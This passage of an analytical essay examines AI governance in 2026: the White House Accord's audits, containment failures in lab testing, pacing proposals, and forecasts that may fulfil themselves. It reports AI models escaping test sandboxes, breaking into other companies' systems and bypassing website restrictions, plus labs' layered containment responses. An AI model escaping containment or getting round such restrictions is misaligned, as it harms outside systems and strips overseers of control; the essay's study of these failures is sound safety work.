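- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that somebody acts on them.

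The Accord's promise of assessments is better than a bare assurance that all is well. The stated aim is to give companies, customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended" (quoted in Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). But a lenient audit can also produce confidence if nobody notices that it is lenient. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine very little, or assess controls it had helped design.

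Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from strict standards, but financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron for other services than for auditing its books. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

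The Accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to some. By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the White House says each company "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has found anything, and the auditors may start work before the minimum standards exist. The companies may be acting in good faith, since they have to hire auditors first and a rushed audit would be worth little. But in January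 officials could truthfully announce that the companies had kept all their promises, even though the public would know nothing more about whether the models are safe.

Whether the Accord leads to neglect depends on what would have happened without it. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit the development of AI, so the Accord probably did not displace a federal law that was about to pass. NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The Accord also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Requirements have followed voluntary commitments before. The Biden administration obtained such commitments from AI companies in July 2023, and in October it issued an executive order requiring some companies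 to report their safety tests, though Trump later revoked it.

The 2023 commitments also show that companies can make a promise and leave much of it undone. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 16 companies only about half of the available points on average. The scores counted only what companies had disclosed, so a low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure.

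Outsiders cannot tell good unpublished work from no work at all, so silence is itself a problem. In September 2026 a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing the most capable models (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). There can be good reasons to keep the details of dangerous tests secret, but they don't apply to other parts of a framework, such as who does the testing and what happens when a model fails.

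### Containment in 2026

A more technical reassurance is that companies can test dangerous abilities safely by keeping models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But in several 2026 incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, models reached beyond their test environments. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left an environment connected to the internet.

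Anthropic wrote a month later that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)). It should also have verified the isolation, set explicit limits in the model's instructions and monitored tests closely enough to stop them. Companies run many thousands of such tests, so a single layer that fails in one test out of a hundred would fail often. Three independent layers with that failure rate would all fail together in only one test out of a million.

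Parts of this account resemble the steps of complacency. For example, human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. But Anthropic was still worried about security. In the spring it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. That effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. People worked hard on the dangers they had in mind but neglected the test environments, which they assumed were sealed.

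The incidents do not refute every earlier reassurance. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. The report covered the models in use in summer 2025, while the 2026 incidents involved later models and fell far short of a catastrophe.

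Both companies tightened their controls. Anthropic paused some of its tests and training, and introduced software that blocks a model's attempts to escape and alerts a person. In October, it cut off live web access for internal evaluations after finding that its Claude models had also submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for part of September and now trains such models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

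This supports the main reply to worries about complacency, which is that hopeful people also do most of the work. An engineer who thinks containment nearly works has good reason to fix the remaining faults. Spreading bad news can also help, as when Anthropic looked for its own incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. The experiment with good news about carbon emissions is weak evidence about engineers whose job is to find faults.

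But learning from incidents works only if the early ones are small, somebody reports them, and people draw a broad enough lesson. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima. The centre opened in 2010, and staff managed the 2011 disaster from it. But TEPCO had not asked what else, besides an earthquake, could cut off power to a reactor.

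### When reassurance rests on checking

A useful way to test a reassurance is to ask what would make the speaker withdraw it. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to break out under close supervision before the real tests begin. An escape would disprove the claim that the sandbox is secure. By contrast, Japanese officials had avoided drills and upgrades that could have exposed weaknesses in their claim that reactors were safe, in order to protect that claim.

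The date and scope of a claim matter for the same reason. Bowman and colleagues said which models and which kind of harm they meant, and published an independent review from the research organisation METR alongside their own, so a reader can see when their verdict is out of date. People may go on repeating a claim with no date or scope, such as "AI is under control", about models built since anyone last checked.

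Problems also arise when the main purpose of safety work becomes calming people. On the day of the Accord, Sam Altman said that OpenAI needed to make very confident safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". A sound safety case may well reduce anxiety, and there is nothing wrong with welcoming that. But a company that judges its safety cases by how well they calm the public has a reason to leave out the worrying parts, much as the Japanese regulator preferred a drill about snow.

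Somebody also has to be able to act on a bad result. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which grades plants and shares lessons among them. In the 1980s it repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the federal regulator found that operators had been sleeping on duty, and shut the plant down. The industry's inspectors had seen much of the trouble first, but the owner dealt with it only after an outside body used its power to close the plant. The White House Accord gives no agency similar power over an AI model that fails its audit.

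## How an expectation of failure can be reversed

Telling depositors to stay calm does little to stop a bank run, because people who think their bank is sound may still want to withdraw their money before everyone else does. In 1932 President Hoover campaigned against hoarding cash, but a new wave of runs followed within a year. Merton thought the remedy was to change what depositors had reason to expect. Federal deposit insurance, which began in January 1934, covered each depositor for up to $2,500 if an insured bank failed. By Merton's figures, about 2,276 banks a year suspended operations around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after Congress created the insurance.

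Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explain why such a promise works. Suppose 100 people deposit $1 each. The bank invests the money, and each dollar returns $1.50 if the bank can wait but only $1 if it has to sell early. Anyone may withdraw $1.10 early. If only the 20 people who need cash do so, the other 80 later get about $1.46 each, so they are right to wait. If everyone withdraws early, the money runs out after about 90 people, so anyone who expects a run should join it. Deposit insurance guarantees that people who wait will be paid whatever the others do. Nobody then has a reason to run, and in the model the government never has to pay.

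Insurance was only one cause of the calm after 1933. Many weak banks had already closed. In March 1933 President Roosevelt shut every bank until examiners could check it, and by early April, months before the insurance began, people had returned about a billion dollars to the banks. Roosevelt had also gone on the radio to reassure the public. His appeal worked where Hoover's had not, probably in part because the government had just inspected the banks that reopened.

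Insurance can also make depositors complacent, because they have less reason to care what their bank does with their money. By 1989 a separate federal insurance fund for savings and loan associations was short by about $200 billion.

Merton concluded from the banks that a self-fulfilling prophecy in general "operates only in the absence of deliberate institutional controls". He doubted that education alone could end racial prejudice, and pointed to a housing project in Pittsburgh where half the families were Black and half white. Only one in 25 white residents had expected relations to go smoothly, but three-quarters of the most apprehensive later said people got along fairly well. Living together had changed their expectations, though people willing to move there may have been easier to persuade than most.

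Just as a government reassured depositors, it can reassure rival AI companies by holding them all to the same rule. No authority can hold the United States and China to a common rule, so each would have to give the other reasons to trust it.

### Costly steps, conditional promises and verification

In an assurance game, one side can make the other more willing to hold back by taking a step that a side bent on racing would avoid. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is willing to hold back. If a willing rival would take the step 80 percent of the time and a rival bent on racing only 20 percent, seeing the step should raise the observer's estimate to 80 percent. If the step requires so little sacrifice that a rival bent on racing would take it 70 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 53 percent.

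A conditional promise, such as "we will not test unless you do", addresses the fear of being the only one to hold back. The side that makes the promise can resume testing as soon as the other cheats, so it risks less by going first. But it needs verification to notice the cheating in time. Verification also makes promises more believable, since a government that expects to be caught has less to gain by lying.

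The psychologist Charles Osgood combined these ideas in the early 1960s in a plan called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, takes it without waiting for an agreement, and invites the other to reciprocate. If the other side does, the next steps can be larger. If it takes advantage instead, the first side responds firmly but leaves the offer open. No step should endanger the country that takes it, so a government can begin even when it barely trusts its rival.

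### The thaw of 1963

In early June 1963, according to *How JFK Moved the World Towards Peace*, Americans and Soviets were each convinced that the other would never uphold a treaty. On June 10 President Kennedy called for a new attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Five days later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said his country had stopped producing strategic bombers. The two governments set up a hotline that month. They and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 25 and signed it on August 5, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

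Russia Matters reports that the two sides consulted informally before taking their reciprocal steps, but did not negotiate them in detail or verify them. Khrushchev called this "a policy of reciprocal example". The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later named the episode the "Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a test of ideas like Osgood's.

It is hard to tell how much Kennedy's halt contributed to the treaty. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) credits the halt with leading quickly to the treaty, but the speech that announced the halt also announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, as the U.S. State Department's *328. Editorial Note* records. The governments had therefore agreed to talk before the halt could have persuaded either of them. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both eight months earlier. American officials had also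 been negotiating since 1961, and a Hoover Institution essay uses those talks to show what a small, specialised federal agency can contribute.

The treaty was also easier to reach because it did not cover underground tests and needed no on-site inspections, as Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013) explains. The opening steps also required little sacrifice, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and missiles were making bombers less important.

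In an earlier attempt at restraint, the three powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of explosions. The thaw of 1963 had also stalled by the autumn. Etzioni's explanations included excessive public hopes, objections from West Germany and an approaching American election. The gestures probably hastened a treaty that both governments already had reasons to want, which is useful but much less than creating trust between enemies.

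### How AI leaders' position changed in 2026

In a January 2026 essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei described powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He argued that nobody could stop AI or even slow it much, because other companies and authoritarian governments would keep developing it. According to Quartz, he also called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

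By September the same author was writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". In between, on June 4, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code.

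A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means limiting how fast the most capable AI improves, without halting it. More than 1,200 people soon signed the letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, under rules that would bind every company at once. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

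John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher at OpenAI who privately favoured slowing down might have assumed that nobody at Google agreed, but the letter made that harder to believe. The letter could reassure rivals for the same reason that a public claim that they are in a race alarms them.

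The letter still made a version of the race claim, describing "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. But the signatories treated that pressure as a problem for governments to solve rather than a reason to give up.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an outside count that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed the letter. The signatories were a small minority, but an unusual number of them were senior. The letter was not purely a case of employees opposing their management, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with its wording. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has long warned about AI, became more optimistic when it appeared. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought that it understated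 the danger, and that its call for security measures and oversight made superintelligence sound like an ordinary engineering problem.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) attributed the change of position mainly to changes in AI. Slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, Amodei wrote, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 there was plenty to study. AI had also begun to speed up its own development, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. These changes made slowing down more useful without requiring more faith in competitors, which is partly why the claim that it was hopeless had weakened.

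Amodei proposed three steps that require progressively more trust:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

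Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said he would commit to similar outside oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported the ability to slow down before the essay, and Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist, cited his support when she signed the July letter. President Trump was much less receptive. Supporting the ability to slow down is also easier than slowing down, and only Altman's reply included a promise that others could check.

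The proposals became more concrete on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recommended laws on testing and auditing, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, to the following January. But Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", so part of the earlier January verdict had not changed.

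On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

A shared number would make it easier to tell whether a rival was keeping to a limit. But Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. All three would welcome such limits but prefer other ways of pacing.

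### How much time the measures buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

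The waiting periods would do more if companies kept to them as AI took over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) studied these periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* using the same group's model, so their results are not independent confirmation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies report how they use their computing power, that an independent auditor check the reports, and that a cap limit the share used to make AI more capable.

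| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| The same wait lasting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
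| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to the point where AI rapidly improves itself (Larsen and Dean) |

These numbers come from models of a process that nobody has yet observed, and Lifland stresses that they are uncertain. Still, Amodei hoped in September for "an extra year or two", and two or three days is less than 1 percent of a year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed the reduced speed from 50 to 85.

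### Whether the signal matters more than the delay

A small delay could still be valuable if it led competitors to hold back too. Osgood's plan starts with small steps for this reason, and Kennedy's halt in testing did little by itself to limit nuclear weapons. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators is the best evidence that companies respond to one another. Amodei also reports that companies become much more interested in a responsible practice when recruits who turned them down say they chose Anthropic because of it.

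But the training delay is only weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else or thought a more careful company was worth more. Either way, they did not seem to expect the delay to cost Anthropic much, so a company determined to race might have done the same.

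Anthropic could send a stronger signal by following Osgood more closely. It could promise to extend its 14-day wait to 60 days if OpenAI and Google adopted waits of their own, and let evaluators confirm that it had kept its promise. Competitors would then know what they would get in return for restraint.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) raises a deeper problem with leading by example. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top" and says it works best for the company in front. But staying in front means building powerful AI quickly, which pushes competitors to hurry as well. The example does more good than the speed does harm only if competitors copy enough of the leader's caution, and the promises so far show only that they copy some of it.

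### Antitrust law and the advantage of the leaders

Public statements that help companies trust one another can also look like collusion. On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less, and a promise to release better models more slowly can look like such an agreement.

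Amodei had already described some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow exemption for talks about safety. Altman said safety work does not need to wait for an exemption. The suit may fail, but a company's lawyers could still advise against the conditional promises that would be most useful, such as "we will wait if you do". A law that bound each company separately would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

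Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf points out that Anthropic already follows many of the practices it wants the government to require of others. Such rules could entrench the leading companies, since small newcomers would find it harder to afford audits and resident evaluators.

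Limits on the pace of progress, by contrast, bind the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. A leader that wanted only to protect its position would prefer expensive paperwork to a cap on its best model. One test of Karpf's charge is therefore whether Anthropic keeps supporting limits that would make it lose its lead.

Karpf is more convincing on evaluators. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and regulators can impose large fines. An evaluator whom Anthropic admits voluntarily has no such power, and one who earns a fifth as much as the engineers working alongside them may end up applying for a job there. If competitors suspect this, they will not trust the evaluators' reports, and verification will do little to change their expectations. The White House Accord did not give evaluators legal force, but Amodei's November proposals would,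 by making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block dangerous models.

### Chinese suspicion and the case for starting alone

Chinese observers also saw commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to list its shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June call for a pause. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Kennedy kept building missiles while he sought a test ban, so rivalry does not rule out an agreement. But Kennedy offered to stop something that Moscow wanted stopped, while Amodei's plan would keep the chip export controls that Beijing resents.

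Some advocates of pacing think the United States should begin without waiting for China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might come before an international deal. Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Mowshowitz adds that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to restrain China.

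A national pause would be a far more convincing signal than one company's six weeks, because it would be expensive and a government bent on winning would be unlikely to order it. Companies also would not have to trust one another. But China might use the time to catch up, and if Washington then resumed in a hurry, it would have less time left for safety than before. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. On that estimate, the United States could start slowing down alone, but China would have to join for the slowdown to last long enough.

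## How to test and state a verdict that may change its own truth

People can dismiss an unwelcome truth by calling it self-fulfilling. If an analyst predicts that an AI treaty will collapse, and it does, the treaty's supporters can blame the prediction even if the treaty would have collapsed anyway. They could say the same after any failure that somebody predicted, so the charge needs separate evidence that the prediction contributed to the collapse.

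People have probably made this charge wrongly about many banks, because runs seldom destroyed solvent ones. The Bank of the United States collapsed in December 1930, and the economist Milton Friedman later said that a run had brought down a "perfectly good bank". Other researchers found that it had expanded rapidly, lent heavily on property while prices were falling, and used fraud to hide its weaknesses. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews 160 years of American evidence and concludes that failed banks almost always had weak finances, whether or not they suffered a run. Strong banks facing a run could borrow from other banks, raise new capital or suspend withdrawals.

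Correia and colleagues use a simple model to show when a run can still be the real cause of a bank's failure. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million and has $20 million in cash, plus loans that borrowers will repay later. Closing the bank early would destroy a fifth of the loans' value. If the loans will bring in less than $80 million, the bank will fail even if nobody panics. If they will bring in $100 million or more, the bank could repay every depositor even if it closed early, so nobody has a reason to run. Between those amounts, the bank survives if depositors wait and fails if they all run.

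On average, creditors of failed banks recovered 75 percent of what they were owed. In the model, a bank with that recovery rate could have been solvent before it closed only if the closure destroyed at least a quarter of the value of its loans. Correia and colleagues therefore think that most failed banks were already insolvent, though they allow that runs may matter more in the most severe crises.

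Similarly, some AI treaties may fail whatever people believe, others may succeed regardless, and the rest may depend on what people expect. In the race games, expectations decide the outcome only when the payoffs make cooperating worthwhile for a side that trusts the other to cooperate. Anyone who says that pessimism is wrecking a treaty has to show that expectations could decide whether it succeeds.

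### Four tests

**Did the belief come before the behaviour?** A government that started an AI programme before it heard of a rival's plans did not start it because of those plans. But a belief that came first is only weak evidence that it caused the behaviour, because people who correctly foresee a failure also speak before it happens. A stronger test also accounts for the starting point. Biggs describes studies of Michigan schools that tested whether teachers' expectations predicted pupils' later results after accounting for the pupils' earlier results. A similar study of AI would test whether officials' expectations predict how much work their government later does on a treaty, after accounting for the size of its AI industry and its earlier policies.

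**Did similar people with different beliefs act differently?** Experiments answer this best, but they tend to understate the effect of a belief. Surgeons once had impressive success relieving chest pain with a new operation, but sham operations later showed that the procedure had no physical benefit and that belief had produced the relief. The sham operations also relieved less pain than the original ones had, probably because patients respond more to an enthusiastic surgeon who is treating them "for real". Likewise, reading a survey's paragraph about an AI race may affect people less than hearing about one from trusted colleagues for years.

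**Would incentives alone explain the result?** In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was far ahead, but the Kennedy administration kept expanding its missile force. The false belief may have helped to start the expansion, but other motives were enough to sustain it. Economic historians apply this test to bank failures by checking how many they can predict from the banks' accounts. In *Failing Banks* (2026), Correia, Luck and Verner found that simple accounting measures predict failures well in data from 1863 to 2024, which leaves less for panic to explain. The test needs care with AI, because a government's incentive to race may depend on what it expects its rival to do.

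People who blame pessimism for the lack of an AI treaty should say what observation would refute the charge. They might agree to drop it if China rejected a serious offer that it could verify and that required little sacrifice. The charge would also look weak if governments that thought a treaty feasible did no more work on one than governments that didn't. Pessimists should likewise say what would change their minds, for example a trial in which inspectors reliably found training runs that a company had tried to hide.

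Passing these tests shows how a claim became true, but does not make it false today. An analyst writing in 1952 would have had to report that the hydrogen bomb was nearly impossible to stop, even though officials' beliefs had helped make it so.

### Can a published forecast come true?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to a forecast and so change what it was forecasting. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year showed that such reactions do not necessarily make accurate forecasts impossible, because a forecaster can look for a number that is still correct after people have reacted to it.

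Suppose a candidate would win 52 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every point by which a published forecast exceeds 50, the candidate loses half a point because some supporters decide they can stay at home. If a pollster publishes 52 percent, the candidate gets 51, but a forecast of 51⅓ percent would be exactly right.

There is a forecast that would come true if published whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain why with a drawing. It is a square with the published forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100 percent. The diagonal from the bottom left to the top right marks the forecasts that come true. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil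 or leaving the square must touch that diagonal.

If the chance of an event jumps when the forecast passes a certain level, there may be no correct forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast, so no single number is correct. Jumps happen because people use cut-offs, as when school counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted chance of success is below a certain level. A ministry that funded only projects forecast to have at least an even chance of success would also create a jump.

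Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. Nobody has measured how governments react to forecasts about AI treaties. Jordan (1980) also found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, even in an otherwise well-behaved model economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

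### Stable forecasts and useful ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to machine-learning models. If a bank's model rates a customer as likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if, on the data that result from its use, no other model would have a lower average error. If the bank retrained a stable model on its new data, it would get the same model back. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if people's behaviour changes only mildly when the model changes and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions, but otherwise the retraining may never settle on one model.

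A stable forecast can have a larger expected error than an unstable one. In an example adapted from the same paper, an event's chance is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is 75 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.188. Publishing 83 percent instead raises the chance to about 77 percent and lowers the expected squared error slightly, to 0.183, because the event is now closer to certain and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning how the world already is. Clients who reward forecasters only for accuracy may therefore reward them for steering.

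### An example with effort

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the effort people put into governing AI is 4v(1 − v), where v is the published chance that governance succeeds. Effort is zero when the published chance is 0 or 100 percent, and greatest when it is 50 percent. If full effort succeeds 60 percent of the time, the true chance of success is 0.6 times the effort, or 2.4v(1 − v).

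| Published chance | Effort | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 36% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 60% |
| 58.3% | 97.2% | 58.3% |
| 90% | 36% | 21.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

An analyst who publishes a 10 percent chance that governance will succeed is too pessimistic, and one who publishes 90 percent is far too optimistic, but both forecasts lead to a true chance of about 22 percent. Only forecasts of zero and about 58 percent match the chance they produce. An analyst who starts at 10 percent and keeps publishing the latest true chance would publish about 22, 41 and 58 percent in turn, and then stay close to 58. One who starts at zero learns nothing, because nobody tries and governance fails. That forecast gets a perfect accuracy score, so a good record does not justify pessimistic forecasts that stop people from trying.

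These results assume that everyone believes the forecast, that governance cannot succeed without effort, and that all effort depends on the forecast. Any of these assumptions may be wrong. If half the effort came from people whose jobs or legal duties kept them working regardless of the forecast, a forecast of zero would lead to a 30 percent chance of success and so be false. The forecast that came true would be about 59 percent. The experiments on messages about AI and the climate suggest that real reactions are much weaker than those in the table.

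The result also depends on the assumption that full effort succeeds 60 percent of the time. If it succeeded only 20 percent of the time, no forecast above zero would prove accurate once published. Publishing a forecast of 20 percent would lead to a success rate of about 13 percent, and publishing 13 percent would lead to about 9 percent.

Confidence might also raise effort instead of lowering it. Mises (1962), in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, observed that people who trust a welcome prophecy may become idle or work harder. If effort equalled the published chance, publishing 90 percent would yield an actual chance of 54 percent instead of 21.6, though again only a forecast of zero would come true. Suppose instead that everyone works fully if the published chance is at least 50 percent and nobody works otherwise. Any forecast of 50 percent or more then yields an actual chance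 of 60 percent, and any lower forecast yields zero, so both 60 percent and zero are correct forecasts.

Palacio-Vera calls people who cooperate when they expect others to "trackers", and people who cooperate when they expect others not to "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic on it are hermits. In Palacio-Vera's model, a group of only trackers will fulfil almost any forecast that it fully believes, so the forecaster's main problem is being believed. With enough hermits, the group settles at a level of cooperation that does not depend on the forecast, provided people only partly adjust their expectations after each mistake. Rival governments that would hold back if they trusted each other resemble trackers, while citizens who relax when they hear that others have AI under control resemble hermits. The same published number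 may therefore encourage diplomats and make voters complacent.

### Whether analysts may shade a verdict

If a gloomy forecast discourages people, an analyst may be tempted to publish a more hopeful one. In the table, the most helpful forecast is 50 percent, which yields 60 percent. The honest forecast yields 58.3 percent, so the analyst would gain less than two percentage points by lying.

The temptation to exaggerate can be much greater. Suppose people work only if they hear that the chance of success is at least 50 percent, and their full effort would succeed 40 percent of the time. If the analyst publishes 40 percent, nobody works and governance fails. If the analyst publishes 50 percent, people work and governance has a 40 percent chance of succeeding. If failure meant a catastrophe, many people would think a lie of ten points justified.

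Past results alone might not reveal that an analyst has inflated a forecast. Someone would need around a hundred similar forecasts to tell events with a 50 percent chance from events with a 40 percent chance, and there will never be a hundred AI treaties. But colleagues talk and drafts leak. Once readers suspect that analysts add ten points, they will subtract ten, so an inflated 50 will have no more effect than an honest 40 did. Readers will also subtract ten from an honest 50. Similarly, if analysts exaggerate a danger to rouse people, those people may ignore the next warning.

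Shading the number also harms people who need it for other decisions. Suppose a treaty's failure would cost a country 100 unless it had already spent 50 on defences that would prevent the harm. If the treaty has a 40 percent chance of success, the expected loss without defences is 60, which is more than they cost, so the country should build them. If an analyst publishes a chance of 55 percent to encourage diplomats, the expected loss appears to be only 45, and the misled defence ministry leaves the country unprotected.

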